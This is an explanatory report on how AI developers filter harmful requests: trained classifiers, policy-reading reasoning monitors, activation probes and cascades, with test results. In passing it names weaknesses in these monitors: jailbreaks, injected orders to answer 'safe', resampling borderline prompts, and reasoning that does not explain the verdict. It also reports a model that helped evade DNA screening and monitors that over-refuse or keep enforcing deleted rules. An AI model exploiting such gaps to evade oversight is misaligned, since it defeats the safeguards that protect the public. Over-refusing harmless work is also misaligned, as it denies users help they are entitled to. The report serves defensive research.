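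The updated version can't be credited with the prototype's record against human attackers, because the two had different constitutions. Sharma and colleagues partly addressed this difference by applying the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution. The resulting system had a false-positive rate of about 1.7% on Claude.ai traffic and resisted a sample of the red-teamers' prompts better than the prototype had. But the red-teamers had designed those prompts against the prototype and never had the chance to attack the new system.

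### HaloGuard, an open version for prompts

Anthropic has not released its classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes two models that their developers, at the company Astroware, call the first implementation of the idea that anyone can download. The models have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small for language models. They read only the prompt and return a verdict of safe or unsafe with the category of harm.

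*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a report on a filter for AI agents, describes using 74 open language models to write pairs of risky and harmless examples from written definitions of each risk.

HaloGuard's constitution has 29 policies on harmful content, covering subjects such as weapons, malware and eating disorders, and 17 lists of ordinary harmless content. The developers used these to generate about 1.26 million prompts. About 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful category, and 17% are everyday requests.

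For each harmful subcategory, the constitution lists the legitimate uses that a classifier is most likely to confuse with it. Under arson, for example, it lists words such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern", along with the fire investigators and science teachers who also use them. The generating model then writes each harmful prompt together with its harmless counterpart. Disguises such as role-play or encoded text are later added to both kinds of prompt, so that a classifier cannot infer the label from the disguise alone.

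Language models tend to write cleaner, more explicit requests than real users, who write fragments and make mistakes. To make the prompts less tidy, the developers also started each generation from a real or benchmark prompt and had the model match its length and tone in the new pair.

#### Forty-six languages

In an early HaloGuard design, the developers translated only the harmful prompts. The classifier learned to treat text in non-Latin scripts as dangerous, and it labeled the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" harmful with near certainty. The developers responded by translating harmful and harmless prompts together, into 46 languages besides English.

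Checking the translations was difficult. A translation model once refused in Swahili, and the refusal entered the data as a harmless prompt because the filter detected only English refusals. Another model, which checked whether translations kept the harmful meaning, rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that manual review and another check had found accurate. The developers switched this check off for Amharic and some other African languages, so these translations get less scrutiny.

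Balanced translation only partly solved the original problem. The table shows false-positive rates from the developers' own multilingual test and the share of harmful prompts in each language group's data.

| Language group | Harmful share of data | False positives, small model | False positives, large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 26.7% | 16.2% | 12.7% |
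| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Arabic, Persian, Urdu | 27.7% | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 30.1% | 62.7% | 52.6% |
| Indic languages | 28.7% | 68.5% | 60.7% |

A filter that blocks more than half of harmless prompts in Hindi or Thai would be useless in those languages. The developers partly attribute the false alarms to a shortage of harmful examples in the Indic and Southeast Asian data, but their figures don't support this. The Chinese, Japanese and Korean data has a smaller share of harmful examples, yet those languages have far fewer false alarms. A shortage of harmful examples would also be more likely to make a classifier miss harmful prompts than flag harmless ones. Poor translations or too few convincing harmless examples seem more plausible causes. The published breakdown gives no results for the African languages, which make up 8.4% of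 the data.

#### Results in English

On seven public tests, the small model averaged an F1 score of 90.9 and the large one 92.1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only if both are high. The best of the other open filters averaged 87.0, although it had 7 billion parameters. The small model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones.

It's unclear what the larger model, *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, adds over the smaller one. One table in *HaloGuard 1.0* gives it a miss rate of 7.7% and a false-positive rate of 4.7%, which would mean better recall. Another gives 9.6% and 3.5%, which would mean fewer false alarms but no gain in recall. The abstract agrees with the second table, but Astroware advertises "materially better recall" on the model's page.

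HaloGuard's lead over other filters may also come partly from familiarity with the style of the test prompts. Its largest advantages were on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, and its developers had used prompts from the training portions of both collections as style examples. They excluded the test portions, but the training prompts probably still made those tests easier. Familiarity can't fully explain the lead, because HaloGuard also led by more than six points on OpenAI's moderation test, which is not among the listed sources.

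Good scores on public tests are a poor guide to how a filter handles unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared open filters on public tests and on newly written attacks, and every filter did worse on the new attacks. The most stable one lost 6.5 percentage points, while Nvidia's fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. The comparison did not include HaloGuard, which came out later.

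#### What HaloGuard cannot check

HaloGuard does not screen replies, so a harmful prompt it misses gets no second check unless a developer adds another filter. It was trained on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens, while the average input in Anthropic's early 2025 sample was about 16 times as long. HaloGuard's developers suggest splitting long inputs into overlapping pieces and flagging the whole input if any piece looks harmful. This would find a dangerous request surrounded by filler, but it takes more computing, and a request scattered across distant pieces could still look harmless in each one.

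These classifiers are also weak on prompts that mix languages, such as Hindi and English in one sentence, because each translated training example uses only one language. Many people mix languages every day, so this weakness affects ordinary users as well as attackers.

### Speed, new rules and real users

A trained classifier is fast because it doesn't write out any reasoning, and a small model is often enough. This matters because a monitor may have to check every message a chatbot receives. Training can also make a classifier more accurate. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples could outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its open reasoning monitor.

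The disadvantage is that rule changes take longer to put into effect. If Anthropic wanted its chemical weapons filter to restrict another group of chemicals, someone could edit the constitution in minutes, but the classifiers would still apply the old rule. The team would have to generate and check new examples, retrain both classifiers, set new thresholds and test again for false alarms.

Synthetic data makes updating a classifier much quicker than when people had to find and label the examples. Sharma and colleagues could respond to weaknesses during development without collecting new data by hand. Training can also be quick. HaloGuard's small model took eight hours on two high-end processors, and the large one took 31. These times exclude generating and checking 1.26 million prompts. A careless update could also block prompts that the old version had correctly allowed.

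It is harder to tell whether invented prompts resemble real ones. A constitution can list only the harmless uses its writers think of, and the generating model fills in each category with typical examples. A farmer's question about an unusual pesticide might be missing from both. OpenAI's 2022 results suggest that the gap between invented and real prompts can be large, although GPT-3's writing was much worse and less varied than that of later models.

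Developers can find many of these false alarms by running a new classifier on real traffic, as Anthropic did, and adding the blocked subjects to the permitted list. Misses are harder to find this way because real attacks are rare and the classifier labels successful ones harmless, so they don't stand out among millions of ordinary conversations.

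## Reasoning models that read the specification as they judge

A trained classifier needs retraining whenever the policy changes. A reasoning monitor can avoid this by reading the policy along with every item it judges, so an edited policy applies from the next item.

gpt-oss-safeguard works like this. A developer puts the policy where a chatbot's standing instructions would normally go, and the content where the user's message would go. As OpenAI explains in its guide, the model writes its reasoning in one channel and its verdict in another, in whatever format the policy asks for. The verdict can be a single digit, a digit with the number of the broken rule, or a longer answer with a confidence level and a short justification. Developers can also choose between low, medium and high reasoning effort. OpenAI recommends asking for a justification because it makes the model reason more carefully,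 although the guide has no measurements of this.

### From lists of categories to whole policies

Meta's Llama Guard (2023) was an early version of this idea. Meta trained a language model to classify user prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, and put the list of harm categories in the model's own prompt. Developers could replace the list with their own, but the model had learned from examples labelled under Meta's categories.

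This makes it hard to steer. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with a recent successor, Llama Guard 4. The researchers labelled posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and tested how well models could apply its written policy of about 3,000 words. On 1,000 random posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general model it is based on, scored 0.44 with the same policy. Only about 27 of the random posts were harmful, so these scores are rough, but Llama Guard 4 also did worse than Llama 4 on two collections with many more harmful posts.

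Several later monitors, including ShieldLM, DynaGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard and the Mistral-based Shieldstral, are trained to apply whatever rules a developer supplies. In the Bluesky test, Shieldstral had the whole policy but still flagged far too many posts. It found 96% of the harmful posts in the random sample but flagged 34% of all posts, while the general Mistral model found 88% and flagged fewer than 10%.

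### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

OpenAI first developed the method for internal use in a tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by reinforcement fine-tuning. The model receives a policy and an item, reasons about them and chooses a label. It is rewarded if the label matches the judgement of human experts, and training reinforces the kind of reasoning that led to rewarded labels. Experts still have to label examples, as they did for OpenAI's 2022 classifier, but the aim is for the model to learn how to apply a policy rather than to learn one particular policy.

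When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and uses a lot of compute to apply them carefully. It then adjusts the policies as it learns the risks in real use, which presumably means relaxing many of them. Editing a policy can allow one kind of request without changing the other rules, whereas raising a classifier's threshold makes it more lenient about everything.

In some launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute, though OpenAI does not break this figure down by product. Safety Reasoner checks biology and self-harm content that faster classifiers forward to it. It also checks the output of OpenAI's image generator and its video generator, Sora 2, step by step during generation.

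The monitor that OpenAI announced with o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 seems to belong to the same line of work. OpenAI compared the monitor to its own earlier work on image generation, but the announcement does not mention Safety Reasoner. It also leaves out the specifications, the monitor's size, its underlying model and how OpenAI trained it.

OpenAI's statement that the monitor "works from" written specifications is also ambiguous. The monitor may read them with every prompt, or it may have learned them in training, as OpenAI's main reasoning models did. The announcement therefore doesn't show which method produced the monitor's high recall in biology.

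### A worked example

OpenAI suggests that a video game forum could use gpt-oss-safeguard to find posts about cheating. Suppose that a forum for a shooting game has this invented policy:

1. Remove posts that tell readers how to cheat.
2. Cheating means using outside software or altered game files to gain an advantage.
3. Taking advantage of a bug in the game is not cheating.
4. Allow posts that report cheating or complain about it.

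An aimbot is a program that aims a player's weapon automatically. The table shows how a monitor might reason about three posts.

| Post | Reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The guy who won last night was obviously using an aimbot. How do I report him?" | An aimbot is outside software, so the post is about cheating. But the writer wants to report a cheat and gives no instructions. Rule 4 applies. | Allow |
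| "The aimbot still works after the update. Just put the file in your mods folder before you start the game." | The writer explains how to install outside software that gives an advantage. Rules 1 and 2 apply. | Remove |
| "If you crouch by the north gate you fall into the wall, and you can shoot people who can't see you." | The writer explains how to gain an advantage, but through a bug, with no software or altered files. Rule 3 applies. | Allow |

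A filter that searched for the word "aimbot" would treat the first two posts alike.

Suppose players complain about people shooting from inside walls, and the forum's owners change rule 3 to "Taking advantage of a bug in the game is also cheating." The first two verdicts stay the same. The third post now counts as telling readers how to cheat, so the monitor should remove it.

The edit might also make the monitor remove useful posts. A player might describe the same wall so that the game's developers can fix it, and Rule 4 protects people who report cheating but doesn't mention people who report bugs. The owners could look for such cases by running the new policy on old posts before adopting it, which is one of the uses OpenAI suggests for gpt-oss-safeguard.

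Developers can also share policies as plain text. With *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI released a set of teen safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

### How gpt-oss-safeguard scored

OpenAI released two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, both fine-tuned from its open general-purpose gpt-oss models. The larger has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active at a time, and OpenAI says it fits on a single high-end processor. The smaller has 21 billion parameters and responds faster.

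OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with their base models, Safety Reasoner, and gpt-5-thinking, which was then one of the company's main reasoning models.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
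| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

For multi-policy accuracy, the model receives several policies at once and labels each text under all of them. It gets credit for a text only if every label matches the reference. If a model judges each policy correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all seven of seven policies right about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). OpenAI did not publish the number of policies, so outsiders cannot convert 46.3% into single-policy accuracy. If errors were independent, it would correspond to about 86% per policy with five policies and about 93% with ten.

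A score below 50% can therefore be good on this test, and 46.3% was the highest in the comparison among models available outside OpenAI. The score is harder to judge in absolute terms because OpenAI gives no score for human reviewers, who might also disagree with some of the reference labels. The smaller model leads gpt-5-thinking by only 0.4 points, which is effectively a tie.

Fine-tuning raised multi-policy accuracy by 11.5 to 13.8 points, but F1 on the two public sets by only 2.5 to 4.2. One likely reason is that the public sets cover familiar subjects, such as hate and sexual content, that a general model can already flag fairly well. The internal multi-policy test may also resemble the labelling tasks used in training. On ToxicChat, a set of people's questions to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking did slightly better than both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard.

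Whoever writes the content that a monitor judges can try to manipulate the verdict by including instructions, such as an order to answer "safe". In the technical report, OpenAI also tested whether a user's message could make the models produce a phrase that their standing instructions forbade. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model passed 72.8% of these tests, compared with 78.0% for its base model. The smaller passed 51.2%, compared with 63.9% for its base model. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, so the rates may differ when they classify content, but the fine-tuning evidently did not make them better at ignoring such orders.

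### Speed and cost

OpenAI acknowledges that well-trained classifiers can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning takes time and compute. It therefore sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user carries on. The user doesn't have to wait, but may read something harmful before the monitor finishes.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) measured the delay in a comparison of 33 monitors. On plainly worded prompts, Qwen3Guard, the best of the trained classifiers, caught 94.9% of the harmful ones and took 0.19 seconds per prompt. gpt-oss-120b, the base model of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, caught 93.5% and took 0.72 seconds. Both had almost no false alarms, so the slower model had no advantage on these prompts.

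General models did have an advantage when harmless requests were written as jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues found that the median general model flagged 14.2% of these requests, while the median specialised detector flagged 50.4%. The general models all received the same prompt about harm rather than a detailed policy, so these results are better evidence about the trade-offs of using a large model than about the effect of reading a specification.

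Researchers have also tried to reduce the computation that reasoning requires. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) trained a small monitor to do most of its reasoning in internal numerical states instead of words. It writes only a verdict and the numbers identifying the broken rules, so a reviewer can't read why it applied them. It ran about 11 times as fast as a similar-sized model that reasons in text.

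### Policies the monitor has not seen

The main promise of this method is that a monitor can apply a policy that nobody had written when it was trained. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested this on 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty:

- The simplest policies had about 16 rules, which applied independently of one another.
- The next had about 29 rules, some of which made exceptions to others or added requirements in certain situations.
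- The hardest had about 33 rules and used invented concepts, so that models couldn't fall back on what they already knew about safety.

Conversations broke about six rules on average, and the monitor had to list all of them and no others. It received either the whole policy or one rule at a time, with the parts of the policy that affected that rule. The table shows how often the list was completely correct.

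| Model and method | Independent rules | Interacting rules | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

gpt-oss-safeguard almost never got the full list right once the rules interacted. Its score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when it considered them one at a time, so it could understand most of the rules but had trouble combining them. Working this way takes about 29 separate judgements per conversation, which makes a slow method much slower. More reasoning also helped. GPT-5.5 improved considerably on the two harder levels when it had a larger reasoning budget, and hardly at all on the easiest.

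A filter needs only one real violation to block a prompt, not the full list, so these scores understate how well the monitors would block. Even so, when rules interacted, gpt-oss-safeguard's lists of violated rules disagreed with the correct ones on 52% of the rules that appeared in either.

The labels are another source of uncertainty. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and decided the labels by majority vote. Specialists agreed with more than 90% of the labels in the samples they reviewed, so some of the apparent errors may be due to wrong labels. Earlier GPT and Claude models also helped choose the labels, which may favour their successors.

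*SafePro* (2026), a test of AI agents doing professional work, supports the ranking. Given a policy written for the test, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model recognised unsafe tasks much better than Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories. General models acting as judges did much better still.

Monitors built to accept any policy also tend to do best on tests from their own developers. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) made a test in which the policy sometimes changes while the record of an AI agent's actions stays the same. DynaGuard's larger version was right 80.1% of the time on its developers' test but 64.1% on this one, where guessing would give 50%. AdaGuard, the monitor that Feng and colleagues trained, scored 89.5% on their test and 76.8% on DynaGuard's. Each monitor had probably learned something about the style of its developers' test as well as how to apply rules.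 The comparison did not include gpt-oss-safeguard.

OpenAI recommends short policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, but in the Bluesky test general models did better with much longer instructions. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules and exceptions to their short definitions, the share of posts that the models flagged roughly halved and F1 rose by up to 25%.

#### Taking a rule away

A monitor can reach the right verdict without using the rule that justifies it. To test for this, Li and colleagues took conversations that violated a policy and removed from each policy only the rules that the conversation broke, which changed the correct verdict from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it wrote out its reasoning first. DynaGuard changed its verdict in only 36%, although it was trained specifically to follow policies.

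When Li and colleagues deleted the whole policy, the models called nearly everything safe, so the policy clearly affected their verdicts. But when only part of it was deleted, the remaining rules, or the models' own idea of harm, were often enough to sustain an unsafe verdict. In a biology filter, this would mostly mean excessive caution. It would also make a policy harder to relax, because deleting a restriction might not stop the monitor from enforcing it.

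Rearranging the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy, from 81.7% to 74.2% on average. Qwen3-4B's accuracy stayed about the same when it reasoned first, though some of its verdicts changed. All the models in these tests were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

### Different verdicts on the same prompt

A reasoning monitor can also reach different verdicts on the same content under the same policy. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a small difference early in the reasoning can lead to a different conclusion. Developers can reduce this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, but small variations in the computation remain.

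*PolicyGuard* (2026) measures the effect in the review of legal contracts. A model checked the same contracts against the same policies ten times at temperature zero. Its average accuracy was 76.1%, but it was right in all ten runs on only 69.1% of the decisions. Step-by-step reasoning did not help, with figures of 75.5% and 66.6%. The unstable decisions were concentrated in ambiguous policies.

Safety monitoring may be more or less stable than contract review, but Weng and colleagues found that identical runs of GPT-5.4 mini disagreed, which suggests that safety monitoring is also unstable. This matters for security because an attacker whose prompt is near the boundary can send it again and may get a different verdict. A developer could run the monitor several times and block the prompt if any run flags it, but this would multiply the cost and produce more false alarms.

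### Whether the reasoning explains the verdict

OpenAI did not directly train gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning to look a certain way, because it wants developers to see how the model reasons about a policy. As a result, the reasoning can contain invented material. OpenAI warns that this includes language that does not reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply. A reviewer might therefore read a confident reference to a rule that doesn't exist.

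The verdict can also contradict the reasoning. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe monitors that recognise a harmful request in their reasoning but label it safe, and others that reason towards allowing something but block it. Both errors occurred in a monitor the researchers trained on written explanations, and became less common when they removed inconsistent explanations from the training data. A language model judged whether the reasoning and verdict matched, so the measurements are uncertain, but a person reading the output could spot many of these errors.

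It is harder to detect reasoning that fits the verdict but did not cause it. *AdaGuard*'s training can produce such reasoning because it rewards the monitor for listing the right rules without checking whether its explanation is correct. Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their decisions. The models cited similar rules when they agreed on a label and less similar ones when they disagreed. This pattern would be expected whether the rules determined the labels or the models chose a label first and then looked for a rule to support it.

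High scores alone can't show that gpt-oss-safeguard's explanations are accurate either. *RFEval* (2026) tests general reasoning models by inserting reasoning that supports a wrong answer. A model whose answer depends on its reasoning should then give the wrong answer. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, there was no clear relationship between a model's accuracy and how faithfully its answers followed its reasoning (correlation 0.09, 95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31). These models were not working as safety monitors, but gpt-oss-safeguard is also a reasoning model, so the same may be true of it.

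Changing the policy gives better evidence of why a monitor reached its verdict than reading its explanation does. If a monitor removes the post about the north gate and cites the new rule on bugs, the forum's owners can restore the old rule and rerun the monitor several times, since its verdicts vary. If it still removes the post, the cited rule was not the reason, or at least not the only one.

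## How filters are layered over the model's own refusals

Monitors and the models they guard both make mistakes, so companies use several safeguards together. The protection this gives depends on how often each safeguard fails and whether they tend to fail on the same prompts.

### The model on its own

The innermost safeguard is the guarded model's own training. OpenAI's reasoning models learn the company's safety policies through deliberative alignment, a method introduced in December 2024. A model is first given the relevant policy along with each training prompt, and it reasons in writing about which rules apply as it answers. Another model, also given the policy, selects the best answers. OpenAI then deletes the policy from these examples and trains the model on them, so that it learns to apply the rules without being shown them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a model with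 access to the policy scores the answers.

A model trained this way doesn't need the policy text in its prompt, but, like a trained classifier, it needs more training whenever the policy changes.

OpenAI also changed the aim of this training with GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to help fully or to refuse, which works badly for dual-use biology, where a general answer may be safe and a detailed one dangerous. GPT-5 learned to give the most helpful answer that the policy allows, which OpenAI calls a safe completion. Tests of this layer therefore measure how often the output was safe, regardless of whether the model refused or answered in general terms.

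OpenAI used two sets of hard biology prompts to find out how often training alone was enough.

| Test set | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates | 82.9% | 92.1% | 93.6% |
| Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 89.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |

gpt-5-thinking failed on 7.9% of the red-teamers' prompts and 4.3% of the others, and in those cases safety depended on the outer safeguards. OpenAI chose unusually difficult prompts for both sets, so the failure rate in ordinary use is much lower.

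By September 2026, OpenAI was using different test sets. GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology prompts and 97.0% of dual-use ones, compared with 94.3% and 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also needlessly refused 2.2% of harmless biology prompts, twice Sol's rate.

Jailbreaks are a harder test. OpenAI later published jailbreak results for two cheaper models in Astra's family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The table shows how often each model refused without its filters.

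| Purpose of the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biological help | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Severe biological help | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

GPT-6 Luna failed to refuse 26.2% of the high-risk biology attacks, compared with 2.7% for Astra, although OpenAI released the two models less than three weeks apart. Luna's filters therefore have to catch many more attacks. Luna is presumably less capable, so its mistakes may be less dangerous.

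OpenAI also tested the models against attackers that read each reply and change tactics over several turns. A model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of a set number of attempts, so more attempts make the test harder. Astra did better than earlier models, even though OpenAI had not trained it against these attackers.

Refusals can also get worse from one version to the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's disclosure that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused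 all of them. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped, but the same help might also work for a dangerous sequence.

After SecureBio reported that the model's own refusals had almost completely failed, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had blocked every request from the start, because the classifiers stopped what the model did not refuse. SecureBio still considers refusals important, because attackers may get past the classifiers and OpenAI may switch the classifiers off for trusted users.

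### OpenAI's two tiers

A fast topic classifier screens all traffic for GPT-5's reasoning models and passes anything about biology to a reasoning monitor. OpenAI repeats this screening on the user's message, any calls to outside tools and the final answer.

Suppose someone asks why a virus is growing poorly, and the model searches the web before it replies. The monitor checks the question, the search query and the finished reply, so it may flag a later step even if it finds nothing wrong with the question. These repeated checks help less than checks by separate monitors would, because one monitor is likely to make the same mistake about the same subject each time.

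A false alarm from the topic classifier does little harm. On OpenAI's test set, the classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%, so about a quarter of the conversations it passed to the reasoning monitor were not about biology. Checking these uses extra computing, but the user is unaffected if the monitor clears the text. A miss is more serious because the reasoning monitor never checks the text. Developers therefore want a topic classifier that misses very little, even if it passes on a lot of harmless material.

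When people use GPT-5 through another company's product, OpenAI may make users it has already flagged wait until the monitor clears the output. In other cases, OpenAI may check the text while the model is writing.

### Changes in 2026

GPT-6 Astra has the same basic arrangement, now extended to cybersecurity. OpenAI has added topic classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. These run alongside updated versions of the older topic classifiers, and the reasoning monitor checks a message if any of them flags it. If two classifiers each missed 4% of relevant messages, and their misses were independent, only 0.16% would escape both (0.04 × 0.04). But either one can raise a false alarm, so the reasoning monitor has more messages to check.

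OpenAI describes the monitor as a "specially trained safety reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard". This suggests that the monitor receives its policy with each item, a detail that was unclear in the company's April 2025 announcement.

As a further safeguard, activation classifiers can pause Astra's text in higher-risk uses. OpenAI first deployed these classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol and a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Pausing is a sensible response to an uncertain signal because a false alarm only briefly delays the answer instead of blocking it. Worrying conversations also go to the reasoning monitor. OpenAI has to train and adjust the activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

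OpenAI uses the monitor both to back up Astra's refusals and to block some dual-use help that the model's training would allow. Its examples of restricted help include troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus and using AI agents to search for software vulnerabilities on a large scale. OpenAI can give vetted researchers some of this help by changing the filters' settings, without training another model. For accounts it considers a higher cybersecurity risk, OpenAI makes both layers stricter by having the model refuse more requests and the monitor read more of the context.

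### Reading the prompt and answer together

A filter that reads only prompts has to predict what the answer will contain. The same question about a virus might be answered with harmless textbook background or with a restricted laboratory procedure.

A filter that reads only answers can't see the question, which may be needed to tell whether an answer is harmful. For example, "About forty minutes, then let it cool" could refer to a loaf of bread or to something dangerous. Anthropic's 2025 system had separate classifiers for prompts and answers, and further testing revealed harmful exchanges that neither classifier recognised.

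*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first reads the prompt alone, then reads each new batch of answer tokens together with the prompt and everything the model has written so far. Reprocessing a long conversation for every batch would be slow, so the system stores its earlier computations and processes only the new tokens.

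The exchange classifier needed no special training. The team gave its existing prompt classifier, built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the answers as well as the prompts. The new system cost about 50% more to run because a smaller model had previously checked the answers. Red-teamers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt in the new system.

### What a cascade saves

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues' next system was a cascade. An exchange classifier that uses less compute screens all traffic and escalates about 10% of it to a better classifier, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which decides whether to block.

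Anthropic's small classifier looks for signs of an attack, whereas OpenAI's looks for a topic and so will forward a great deal of biology homework. Anthropic's should forward little of that homework to the better classifier, but signs of an attack are harder for a small model to recognize than a topic. Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of the attacks in their internal red-teaming data.

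The cheap classifier costs about a third as much as the better one. If the better one costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.433 units.

The cheap classifier accounts for 0.333 of this, or about 77%, although it cannot block anything itself.

By this calculation, the cascade uses 2.3 times less compute than running the better classifier on everything. The whole system actually used 5.4 times less than the earlier exchange classifier, but updating the better classifier accounted for a factor of 3, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. Some difference between 2.3 and 1.8 is expected because the calculation uses rounded inputs. Even so, most of the saving evidently came from the more efficient classifier.

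Further savings had to come mainly from the cheap classifier, which checks every exchange. Halving its cost would reduce the total cost by about 38%, while escalating 5% of traffic instead of 10% would reduce it by about 12%.

### A probe inside the guarded model

A linear probe makes this initial check almost free by using activations that the guarded model has already computed. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

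z_t = W · ψ_t + b

p_t = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

ψ_t is the list of activations at token t from all the model's layers, W is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The result, z_t, is a logit and can be any number. The function σ turns it into a score between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 3 becomes about 0.95. Training finds the values of W and b that best separate harmful from harmless exchanges.

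Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

#### Smoothing the score

A single token can produce a misleading spike, so the probe averages its logits over the last 16 tokens during training:

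z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose the logit is −4 for 15 tokens of a harmless answer and then jumps to 6 at a word that is common in dangerous texts. Without smoothing, the score at that word would be 0.998, enough to trigger a block. The average logit over the 16 tokens is about −3.4, which gives a score of only 0.03. In a dangerous passage, the logits should stay high for many tokens, so the average would be high too.

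Much shorter or longer windows worked less well. When the probe is in use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it then needs to store only one number.

#### Allowing for harmless openings

The 2025 answer classifier learned to give middling scores to openings that harmful and harmless answers share, because its training gave every token the label of the whole answer. The probe's training uses the same labels but gives more weight to tokens with high scores:

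L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = e^(z̄_t / τ) / Σ e^(z̄_k / τ)

As before, y is the label and BCE is the penalty for a wrong score. The sum in the second line runs over all the tokens the probe scores, so the weights add up to 1. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the team set it to 1.

Suppose a harmful answer has a smoothed logit of −4 in its opening and 3 once the dangerous part begins. A token in the dangerous part then gets about 1,100 times (e⁷) the weight of one in the opening, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless answer, the same formula puts most of the penalty on the highest-scoring tokens, the ones that would cause a false alarm.

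Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges recorded during earlier red-teaming. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against it. It did better than the lightweight classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the one built on Haiku 4.5. The team had set all three to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. A low average refusal rate on general conversations can hide this problem, as it did for chemistry questions in the 2025 system.

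### The combined score and its flag rate

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe reads every exchange, and if its score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well. The system then combines their logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

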